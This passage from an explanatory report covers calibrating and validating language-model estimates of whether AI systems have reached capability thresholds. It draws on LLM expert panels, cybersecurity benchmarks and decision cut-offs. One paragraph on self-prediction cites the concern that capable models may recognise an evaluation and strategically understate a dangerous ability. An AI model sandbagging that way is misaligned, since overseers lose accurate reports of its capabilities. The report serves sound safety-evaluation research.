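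On ordinary questions the gap is often small. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on two mathematics sets, and six of them on three sets of factual questions as well. These are averages over the 36 combinations:

| Method | Labels | Runs per new question | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 |
| BASC applied to token probability | None | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 |
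| BASC with a score learned from hidden states | None | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| Agreement with 100 further runs | None | 101 | 0.090 | 0.125 |
| Same procedure as BASC, fitted to right answers | 400 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 |

Agreement across 100 runs had an ECE of 0.037 in mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions, probably because models repeat false beliefs more consistently than calculation errors. Threshold judgments depend heavily on beliefs about the world, so the factual questions are the better guide. Corrections also transferred unevenly. When Zollo and colleagues fitted BASC on one mathematics set and used it on the other, its correction of token probabilities raised the average ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. The version with a learned score did slightly better than the uncorrected token probabilities.

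BASC exists mainly to save computation. Someone with one important question can simply measure the sample frequency.

### Repairing contradictions between related questions

Logic also constrains estimates. If an agent completes at least 120 of 200 tasks, it has completed at least 100, so the second claim can't be less likely than the first. If exactly one of several outcomes will happen, their probabilities must add up to 1. When a model's estimates break such a rule, we can replace them with the closest set that obeys it. The simplest case is averaging the estimate for a claim with 1 minus the estimate for its negation, as in a prompt ensemble.

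Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "at least 100 tasks" and 0.50 to "at least 120". The closest consistent estimates are 0.45 for both. The same geometric argument applies as before, but logic now defines the set of allowed estimates, so the method doesn't require trusting a reference model. Changing both estimates to 0.45 therefore reduces their combined squared error by at least 0.005, whatever the agent does.

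But the repair can increase the error on the one question we care about. If the agent completes fewer than 100 tasks, the original estimate of 0.40 for "at least 100" was better than the repaired one. Yuan and colleagues make this point with a similar example about an election. The contradiction shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but not which one.

They compared several repairs on the GPT-5.1 forecasts that the √3 multiplier had made worse. They had another model write related questions for each original one, then scored the repaired forecasts on the originals:

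| Repair | Learns from past outcomes | Brier score | Contradictions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.152 | – |
| Closest consistent estimates | No | 0.147 | 100% |
| A language model without special training | No | 0.158 | 100% |
| Average of ten runs | No | 0.142 | 42–53% |
| A language model trained for the task | Yes | 0.138 | 83–86% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten runs left about half of the contradictions but improved accuracy more than perfect consistency did. The best method gave a trained model the forecaster's reasoning for all the related questions, so that it could identify the better-supported estimate. Without the reasoning, the improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. The model also learned from the outcomes of earlier questions, so the method is unsuitable for people without labels.

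Estimates can obey every consistency rule and still be far from the truth. For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 that the agent completes at least 100, 120 and 140 tasks. These estimates contain no contradiction to repair, but if the agent completes 90 tasks, their Brier score is 0.65.

### Using these methods on a capability threshold

| Method | What it needs | What must hold for threshold questions |
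|---|---|---|
| DACA | Token probabilities, a base model, many unlabelled questions | The base model is calibrated where the two models agree |
| BaseCal | Access to the model's base version | The base model's probability for an answer tracks whether it is right |
| Smallest correction | Both models' estimates on many unlabelled questions | The reference is calibrated on those questions |
| BASC | Two runs on each of a few hundred unlabelled questions | The model is right about as often as it agrees with itself |
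| Logical constraints | Estimates for related questions | The logical relations really hold |

None of these methods was tested on the question of whether an AI system had reached a capability threshold. Most experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters and questions with known answers, such as exams and trivia. Tan and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that BaseCal worked better as the models grew, but this result was also for trivia questions, with the ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.112 to 0.044.

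Developers of closed models seldom offer a base version, which is a practical obstacle. DACA can use a small base model from another company instead, as it did for GPT-4o, but it still needs the closed model's token probabilities. The small model may also be unable to interpret a hundred pages of test results, even if it can answer a medical exam question.

Even with full access, there is little reason to expect a base model to be calibrated on these judgments. The theoretical argument that it is calibrated applies to questions like those in its training data. Suppose most of that data describes older systems that fell short, so the base model assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of 200 claims about new systems. A post-trained model that makes good use of the new test results assigns 0.5 to each claim, and half of the claims are true. The smallest correction would lower all of the post-trained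 model's estimates to 0.2 and raise its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.34.

Confirming that a base model is better calibrated than its post-trained version requires labels. Kong and colleagues found that it took an average of 48 to 197 labelled questions in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and 750 in the ninth. Anyone with 200 labelled threshold judgments could use them to fit a correction directly.

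Logical constraints are therefore the safest of these corrections, if a person has checked how the questions are related. An open base model given the same evidence can give a useful second estimate, but this is best reported separately, alongside the main one, for example "0.72 uncorrected; 0.55 from an open base model whose calibration on such questions is unknown".

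## Testing estimates whose answers cannot be observed

Researchers can test the method that produced an estimate even when nobody can check the estimate itself. Risk analysts have the same problem with human experts. They often collect the experts' estimates by the *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The experts first answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers.

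In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave all of these jobs to language models. One model played five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and also wrote the summary. Lorenz and Fritz tested these panels in ways that don't require knowing the answer to the question of interest.

### What failing and passing show

| Test | What failing shows | What passing shows |
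|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on proxy questions | The method makes large errors even where answers exist | Its errors are small on those questions |
| Response to evidence | The estimate comes from something other than the evidence | Evidence moves the estimate the right way, though perhaps too far |
| Higher estimates for higher capability | At least one estimate is wrong | The order makes sense, but every estimate could be too high |
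| Agreement with human experts | The model, the experts or both are wrong | Both may be right, or they may share an error |

Lorenz and Fritz treat failing either of the first two tests as disqualifying. They count agreement with experts only as supporting evidence, because experts make mistakes too.

Failing a calibration test is usually stronger evidence than passing it, especially if the test is short. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to each of 20 independent proxy claims, and it passes if at least 13 are true. A calibrated model passes 97 per cent of the time, but an overconfident model whose claims come true only 60 per cent of the time still passes 42 per cent of the time. With 50 claims and a pass mark of 35, the overconfident model passes only about 10 per cent of the time.

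A biased method can also pass several tests at once. Suppose the right probabilities at three levels of capability are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model adds 1 to the log-odds of each. Its estimates are then 0.40, 0.64 and 0.80. They rise with capability and respond to evidence in the right direction, but they are 20 to 24 percentage points too high.

### Predicting the scores of held-out agents

For proxy questions, Lorenz and Fritz used the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They removed one result at a time, showed the panel the remaining results with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing one. Each panel answered in a single round, without discussion, and the estimate was the mean of its five answers. These are the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points:

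| Benchmark | Agents | Correlation with true scores | Average error | ECE | Average error when guessing the mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (finding, exploiting and patching real flaws) | 10 | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 1.6–2.8 | 12.3 |
| Cybench (40 hacking-competition tasks) | 20 | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 3.0–4.1 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym (triggering 1,507 known flaws) | 23 | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 2.2–2.6 | 16.7 |

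Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. Llama-4 Maverick, the only model tested that doesn't reason at length, did much worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74 and an average error of 10.8 points.

Differences between types of task inflate the BountyBench correlation. All the agents were bad at finding flaws (at most 12.5 per cent) and some were very good at patching them (up to 90 per cent), so guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the average correlation was 0.71.

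Small calibration errors are also hard to detect on benchmarks with 40 tasks. Lorenz and Fritz simulated perfectly calibrated panels and found that chance alone could produce an ECE of up to about 4 or 5 points on BountyBench and Cybench. All five models were within that range. On CyberGym, which has far more tasks, chance could produce at most 0.6 points, so the panels there were slightly but measurably miscalibrated.

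The Brier score better shows how informative the panels' estimates were. On CyberGym, predicting the average success rate of 20 per cent for every agent would score 0.159, and predicting each agent's exact rate would score 0.121. The GPT-5.1 and Opus panels scored 0.128 and 0.127, so each achieved over four fifths of the possible improvement.

On CyberGym, the estimates had their largest gap in the highest bin, where the held-out agent was better than any agent the panel had seen. That agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6 per cent, and the next best scored 60.2. Threshold questions are usually about the newest and strongest system, so the average error over all agents probably understates the error on those questions.

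The panelists also gave a plausible range with each estimate. Depending on the benchmark, the range contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals.

### Taking evidence away and adding it

To test the response to evidence, they repeated the predictions with the agents' identities, the benchmark's description or both withheld:

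| Benchmark | Correlation, only the numbers | Correlation, full information |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (within task types) | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

An uninformed panel should produce a slightly negative correlation, so the negative correlations don't mean that the panels had been misled. Suppose three agents score 10, 20 and 60 per cent, and a panel guesses each agent's score as the mean of the other two because it knows nothing else. Its guesses are 40, 35 and 15 per cent, which fall as the true scores rise, because removing a high score lowers the mean of the rest.

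Most of the improvement came from revealing who the agents were, while describing the benchmark made little difference. The models may have memorized the published scores, a problem that also affects old forecasting questions. Lorenz and Fritz tested this in two ways. First, they asked each model for the agents' Cybench scores without showing it any other results. Opus 4.1 was off by 13.4 points on average and GPT-5.1 by 18.9, which is hardly better than guessing the mean. Second, they looked only at agents whose results appeared after each model's training cutoff. The average error rose from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Opus, differences small enough to be due to chance.

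That answers the objection about memory well, but the descriptions may have revealed part of the result. Lorenz and Fritz generated them automatically from developers' documents and publications, and some contain hints about the Cybench result. The one for Claude 4 Opus includes the phrase "Higher success rate suggests substantially improved autonomous cybersecurity reasoning". Four of the 20 agents, including the two with the highest scores, had no description. Separate results for those four would be a cleaner test, although even a name like "Claude Opus 4.6" suggests that the model is better than its predecessors.

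Using a system's name is reasonable if the model knows how earlier versions performed. But the name won't help if the developer is unknown, and it may make the estimate worse if a new version is unusually strong or weak for its name.

Lorenz and Fritz also read the panelists' reasons, which became more specific when the agents had names. Specific reasons can still lead to a poor estimate. One panelist argued that GPT-4o was "clearly stronger than o3-mini (22.5%)" and estimated that it would score around 30 per cent, but GPT-4o's published score was 12.5 per cent.

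Lorenz and Fritz also tested how new evidence changed estimates of the sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. GPT-5.1's panel first repeated a 2019 study of human experts, then did so again with observations from after 2018. These covered at most six years and showed ice loss close to the earlier trend. The panel's median estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent; for the year 2300 under high warming, for example, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A lower estimate makes sense, but a fifth is a large change to a projection nearly three centuries ahead after so few years of data. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

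One can partly check the size of an update by also asking the model how probable the new evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a model gives a threshold claim a probability of 0.3 before seeing a new test result, and gives that result a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The result should then triple the odds, which raises the probability to 0.56. If the model's new estimate is 0.9, either the update was too large or the model's answers are inconsistent.

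### Raising the assumed capability

Another test is to describe several imaginary AI systems, each more capable than the last, and ask the language model to estimate the risk from each. If a stronger system can do everything a weaker one can, the estimate for the stronger system should not be lower.

SaferAI, which builds quantitative models of AI risk, asks human experts this kind of question. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. They described the model by the hardest Cybench task it could solve. The five tasks they used had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. The probability without any model was 25 per cent. When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions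 to their panels, the estimates rose from task to task, as the human experts' estimates had.

This result is weaker than it seems. The human experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some reported feeling pushed to raise their estimate each time. Lorenz and Fritz's panelists could see their own earlier answers, which made it easy to keep raising their estimates.

In a second SaferAI study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five experts, for estimates about a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For some parts of the attack, the model gave a lower estimate when the assumed system could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that the system could also solve all the easier ones.

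Taken literally, such estimates contradict each other, but the researchers suggest that they may have reflected how relevant each task was to the attack, or may have reflected difficulty better than the researchers' own ranking. The fastest team's time is a rough measure of difficulty, since a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard. One should therefore check that the difficulty levels are ordered correctly before blaming the model.

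The question must also define "can solve." Experts in the malware study asked whether it meant once or consistently, and whether the model had one attempt or several. SaferAI's later guide, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), defines it as succeeding more than nine times out of ten.

The size of the rise matters as well as its direction. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median human expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if language models had several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A test that looked only at direction would also pass a model that raised its estimate from 0.3 per cent to 0.31 per cent, or to 30 per cent.

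### Comparison with human experts

In the malware study, the experts worked in two groups. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points after discussion. The groups had received the same information but interpreted it differently. One thought that a model able to solve hard competition tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought such tasks were too tidy to be strong evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems.

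GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human group's by 5.0 points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 was closer to the first group than the second group was. But this also means that if the second group was right, GPT-5.1's estimates were off by at least 11.6 points on average.

The groups were also very small. Two experts left early, and Murray and colleagues excluded two others for misunderstanding the question, so the last three tasks had estimates from only three experts in the first group and two in the second. Discussion probably widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth task, one member of the first group raised an estimate from 40 to 55 per cent after seeing colleagues' estimates of 55 and 60, while both members of the second group ended at 33.

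In the ransomware study, nine experts estimated ten parts of the attack at five levels of AI capability. On probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was within 6 per cent of the experts on average and never more than 15 per cent away. On quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70 per cent lower than theirs. These errors multiply, because the total risk is the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 60 per cent too low, the total is about 16 times too low (0.4³ = 0.064). In some cases, the experts' estimates implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model's did.

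Lorenz and Fritz repeated this study with their own panels. The table shows median estimates for the most capable assumed system:

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were lower than the experts', but Opus 4.1's were much higher, so no single correction would fix both. The written reasons didn't explain the difference, because both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but gave very different numbers.

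The closer agreement on probabilities is encouraging, but may partly reflect a shared starting point. The experts and the models all received an estimate for the case without AI and had to adjust it. If that estimate is 50 per cent and AI helps a little, both will probably answer about 55. Lorenz and Fritz found that models and experts agreed most when the assumed capability was low and the answer was close to the starting estimate. The sea-level estimates differed more. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about half the human experts'.

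The experts were an imperfect standard. One estimated that a quantity would be a third of what it would be without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability. Murray and colleagues also measured whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. Some did, but others hardly widened theirs. The human estimates as a whole still became more uncertain as the assumed AI became more capable, which makes sense for systems nobody has seen, while the model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

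An earlier validation by Quarks and others (2025) supports the same conclusion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the validation's estimates were coherent and moved in plausible directions, but nobody has shown that they are accurate in absolute terms. According to the ransomware study, the model in these early experiments tended to agree with the more cautious human experts.

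Cost is the main reason to hope that models can do this work. Human experts took eight weeks to estimate one scenario, at a cost of about $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Lorenz and Fritz's GPT-5.1 panel repeated the exercise in 11 minutes for $11.

### Disagreement within and between panels

In the repeated ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz also compared the effect of changing the role with that of changing the model:

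| Average difference per question | First round | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Different roles, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same role, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Discussion removed most of the disagreement between roles but very little of the disagreement between models. The five experts on each panel ended within about half a point of each other, but panels built on different models ended 4.4 points apart. Someone who saw only one panel's final answers might therefore think the estimate was more precise than it was. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the difference between models.

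The roles assigned to a model matter less than one might expect. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed GPT-5.1's estimates by 3.0 points and Opus's by 1.9. Money is probably better spent on a second model than on more elaborate roles.

### When a whole panel misreads the question

One question in the ransomware study asked for the average ransom. The information sheet listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The human experts took the question to be about victims who pay and started from $550,000. Four of the five panelists on each model panel instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks. When the question assumed the weakest AI, the median first-round answers were $180,000 from GPT-5.1, $175,000 from Opus and $550,000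 from the experts.

The question's wording supported both readings, so this was not simply a mistake by the models. But discussion made the problem worse for Opus. One Opus panelist had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the summary reported a panel mean of $254,000 and described one expert as notably higher, that panelist lowered its answer to $275,000 because its original answer was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panelist kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

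Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning. Opus's written explanations to the panel did not mention it, only things like "modest increases". When they stated that the amount was conditional on payment, every panelist's answer for the weakest AI came within 6 per cent of $550,000. Opus still gave higher answers than the experts for the most capable AI, so the clearer wording corrected the starting point but did not resolve a disagreement about how much AI would help.

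The comparison with human experts revealed this gap. Without it, the only evidence would have been the almost perfect agreement between two models from different companies, both of which were estimating the wrong quantity. An easy precaution is to have each panelist restate the quantity, including any condition, before giving a number.

### From a benchmark score to a threshold

A more basic objection is that predicting a benchmark score is different from judging whether a system has met a threshold. In the earlier example, a system had a 0.9 chance of passing a test and, if it passed, a 0.6 chance of having met the threshold. The benchmark experiments test how well a model estimates probabilities like the 0.9. They provide almost no evidence about how well it estimates probabilities like the 0.6, which is the kind the two groups in the malware study disagreed about.

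Lorenz and Fritz accept that proxies, evidence tests and expert agreement can only partly validate a language model's estimates, and argue that the same is true of human experts' estimates. That is a fair reply to someone who would otherwise rely on a human panel, but it doesn't make either kind of estimate more accurate.

SaferAI faced a related objection from a commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, who doubted that benchmark scores are much use for predicting a new model's impact. He suggested giving experts everything known about the model and asking them to estimate the total damage directly. He also argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree on the total, the organisers' formula hides the disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that broad ones lead them to imagine different scenarios. It would like to use both kinds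 and compare them, but has lacked the time and money.

One can easily check whether a language model's probability estimates are consistent by asking for the parts of an estimate in some conversations and for the total in others. If the parts imply a probability of 0.2 and the direct answer is 0.6, the model is either using different assumptions in the two cases or leaving something important out of the parts. The comparison doesn't show which answer is better.

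Jackson and colleagues' report, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. Some participants doubted that simulated experts have been validated well enough, but interest in testing them was strong because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. The report recommends combining model estimates with human oversight. It ranks comparing models above comparing prompts as a research topic, which is consistent with Lorenz and Fritz's experiment, where the choice of model had a larger effect than the prompt.

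It also suggests that controlled trials measuring how much access to a model improves what novices can do are a better proxy than benchmark scores. A panel could predict a trial's result before it is published. This would test the panel's inference from a model's abilities to the help people get from it, but not its judgment of whether that help is "significant" or what real attackers would do. Such trials are expensive and few, so they will supply far fewer labels than benchmarks do.

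### When a model predicts its own success

A system's predictions of its own results are another possible proxy. One can ask an agent to estimate its chance of success before each of 200 tasks, then let it try. This produces 200 labels for that system, and unlike old benchmark results, they can't be in its training data if the tasks are new.

In seven cases in Lorenz and Fritz's experiments, a model predicted the score of an agent that ran on that same model. Claude Opus 4.1 did so on two benchmarks, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 on one each, and Llama-4 Maverick three times on BountyBench. These cases are too few to show whether models predict their own scores better or worse than those of other models, and the reported averages combine them with the other predictions. Since post-trained models tend to be overconfident about their own answers, it would be unsafe to assume that they predict their own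 performance accurately.

Self-prediction also has a problem that predictions about other systems mostly avoid. If an agent wrongly believes that a shortcut will work, the same belief makes it fail the task and expect to succeed. Jackson and colleagues raise a broader concern that the estimates may be circular, because the models making them are built in the same way as the systems they assess. They add that more capable models may recognise an evaluation and answer strategically. Such a model could predict its results on ordinary tasks honestly but understate a dangerous ability. Comparing its predictions with those of another developer's model would help reveal this, unless both models share the error.

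### Running the tests on a threshold estimate

As with recalibration, the proxy test should use older systems to predict newer ones. The model's input should include only what was known before each newer system's release.

The evidence test needs to include a change that should not affect the estimate, such as adding a long document about an unrelated product. If the estimate moves as much as it does after a relevant test result, the model is probably responding to the amount of text. Each capability level should go in a separate conversation, in random order, so that the model can't just make each answer higher than the last.

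It is best to decide in advance what counts as failing, since almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. Suppose hiding a system's name lowers the estimate from 0.72 to 0.41. The name may have led the model to use relevant facts about earlier versions, or the developer's reputation may have influenced the estimate. Adding the earlier versions' test results while keeping the name hidden can help distinguish these explanations. If the estimate returns to about 0.7, those facts can account for the drop. If it stays near 0.4, the original estimate depended on something about the name that nobody has written down, and the 0.72 is much less trustworthy.

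## From a probability to a decision about the threshold

Given an estimated probability that a system has met a capability threshold, a decision-maker can either act as if it has, for example by adding safeguards and delaying release, or carry on as before. A *false alarm* is acting when the system has not met the threshold, and a *miss* is failing to act when it has.

### The action cut-off

If the probability is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and not acting has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is therefore cheaper when

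p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The right-hand side is the probability cut-off for acting. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove that this cut-off is best for calibrated probabilities. Their way of counting costs also avoids overstating the cost of a miss, which is easy to do. Safeguards cost money even when they are needed, so a miss costs the harm minus the price of the safeguards that would have prevented it. If safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm, a miss costs $9 million and the cut-off is 0.10.

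False alarms can also do harm. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of its model Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company later warned that those safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, even work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

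Setting the cost ratio is a value judgment. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list the choices behind any limit on acceptable risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these choices. They also argue that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to determine decisions on their own, which is a good reason to use the formula to check a decision rather than to make it automatically.

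### Calibration near the cut-off

A model can be badly calibrated on average and still support good decisions, as long as its estimates fall on the right side of the cut-off. Suppose two models judge the same 200 claims, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the first 100 claims (15 are true) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Estimate for the other 100 claims (60 are true) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
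| ECE | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Total cost of decisions at a cut-off of 0.10 | 175 | 125 |

Model A looks better on both scores but leads to worse decisions. Its estimate of 0.05 for the first group is below the threshold of 0.10, so we don't act, and the 15 resulting misses give a total loss of 135. Model B's estimate of 0.15 leads us to act, which produces 85 false alarms and a loss of 85. B is much too confident about the second group, but this doesn't change the decision because 0.60 and 0.90 are both above 0.10.

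The Brier score is misleading here because it gives equal weight to every cut-off between 0 and 1, including many that nobody would use. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss from decisions over only a plausible range of cut-offs. If a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c at each cut-off c, the average loss per claim between 0.05 and 0.20 is 0.091 for A and 0.074 for B. Plotting the loss at each cut-off gives a Brier curve, which shows where poor calibration increases the loss most (*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025)).

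*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that if only one cut-off matters, a model's estimates may be "wildly unreliable" everywhere else. Near the cut-off, however, tiny errors can lead to very bad decisions. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) give an example in which 75 of 100 claims are true, and a forecaster gives 0.74 to every true claim and 0.76 to every false one. Changing each estimate by 0.01 would make them all 0.75, which is perfectly calibrated. But someone with a cut-off of 0.75 who used the original estimates would act on all the false claims and none of the true ones.

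Cutoff Calibration Error, a proposed measure, is the largest total gap between predictions and outcomes over any range of estimates. If it is small, comparing the estimates with any cut-off is nearly as good as first applying the best possible correction that preserves their order. It is also easier to estimate reliably than ECE. But its guarantee covers every cut-off at once, so Model A would still score better than Model B.

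All these measures need labels, preferably near the cut-off, and those labels are informative only in large numbers. If a calibrated model rates 50 claims at 0.10, for example, anywhere from 1 to 9 of them (2 to 18 per cent) could easily be true.

### One panel and three corrections

The five-model panel invented earlier had a log-odds mean of 0.143. Without labels for the question, one person might multiply its log-odds by √3, the factor that helped one news-forecasting system and hurt another. Someone who thinks the models are overconfident might halve the log-odds instead.

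| Correction | Log-odds | Probability | Act at a cut-off of 0.10? | Act if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.79 | 0.143 | Yes | 6 false alarms |
| Multiply by √3 | −3.10 | 0.043 | No | 22 false alarms |
| Halve | −0.90 | 0.29 | Yes | 2.4 false alarms |

Multiplying by √3 reverses the decision, as would any multiplier above about 1.23. The choice of correction determines the decision here because the cut-off is 0.10. If false alarms and misses were equally bad, the cut-off would be 0.5 and the choice would make no difference, because both corrections are forms of temperature scaling and neither can move an estimate across 0.5.

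The last column shows when people can ignore the dispute about corrections. All three versions lead to action if people agree that a miss is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm, and none does if they agree that it is less than 2.4 times as bad. They don't need an exact ratio, because many cut-offs lead to the same decision, as *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) also notes.

Another option is to leave the estimate alone and move the cut-off, which *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) considers for badly calibrated forecasts. In this case, moving the cut-off is equivalent to adjusting the estimate. Comparing the adjusted estimate of 0.043 with 0.10 gives the same decision as comparing the original 0.143 with 0.22, and halving the log-odds of the estimate is equivalent to using a cut-off of 0.012. Choosing between 0.22 and 0.012 requires the same missing knowledge about the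 models' errors as choosing between the two adjustments.

### When the threshold is a measured rate

Some thresholds are rates that a test can measure, such as completing half of a set of research tasks. Suppose the best estimate is 46 per cent, as for OpenAI's agents in October, and its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ percentage points. The probability that the true rate is at least 50 per cent is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than 4/σ standard deviations above its mean:

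| Standard deviation | Probability that the threshold is met | Act at a cut-off of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.09 | No |
| 6 points | 0.25 | Yes |
| 12 points | 0.37 | Yes |

The best estimate is the same in every row, so the verdict depends only on the spread and changes when the spread reaches about 3.1 points. A random draw of 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points from sampling alone, which already gives a probability of 0.13.

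Panels of language models are a poor source for this spread. In the cybersecurity experiments described earlier, their ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. Suppose a panel gives a range of 41 to 51 per cent and a reader treats it as a 90 per cent interval. The standard deviation is then 3.0 points and the probability is 0.09, so the reader does nothing. If such ranges contain the true score only 60 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is 5.9 points and the probability is 0.25, so the reader should act.

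Past errors are a better basis for the spread. The strongest panels in those experiments were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of 5.6 to 7.6 points if the errors are normally distributed. If the panels were equally accurate on research tasks, the probability would be between 0.24 and 0.30.

### Reporting the estimate and its repairs

Readers can judge a verdict only if they can see how much of it comes from the models and how much from the corrections. A reasonable procedure is:

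1. Fix the question, the cost ratio and the list of corrections before anyone sees an estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk can create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Someone who would like to ignore the panel's 0.143 only has to discover √3 afterwards.
2. Publish every model's raw estimate and the pooling rule.
3. Apply each correction separately to the raw estimates, and state what it assumes and what evidence supports the assumption.
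4. Say whether the verdict is the same under every defensible correction. A correction is defensible if someone can give a reason to think that its assumption holds for this question. Without that condition, a critic could always find some multiplier that reverses the verdict.
5. If the verdict changes, run a direct test, consult people who know the subject, or treat the threshold as met until better evidence arrives.

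For the panel, the report might read "The uncorrected estimate is 0.143. It becomes 0.043 if the models are as underconfident as one earlier forecasting system, and 0.29 if their log-odds are twice as large as they should be. The cut-off is 0.10, and the threshold is treated as met until a test is complete." The case for the √3 correction, which gives the 0.043, is weak because its record is mixed. Without it, the verdict is clearly to act. With it, the verdict is uncertain, but that still means acting in the meantime if nobody can run a test immediately.

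A test doesn't have to be perfect to settle the dispute. Suppose it detects 80 per cent of systems that have met the threshold and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that haven't:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.043 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 0.143 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

A positive result puts all three versions above 0.10 and a negative result puts all three below it, so people no longer need to agree on a correction.

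Consulting people is less likely to settle the matter. The two expert groups in the malware study differed by almost 17 percentage points, which is enough to put their estimates on opposite sides of a low cut-off. People are most useful when the dispute is about what a word like "significant" means.

OpenAI took precautions with Astra while it continued testing. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and halted Astra work that fell short of the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before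 acting, it would have worked on a Critical model for more than three weeks without those controls.

### Is this too cautious?

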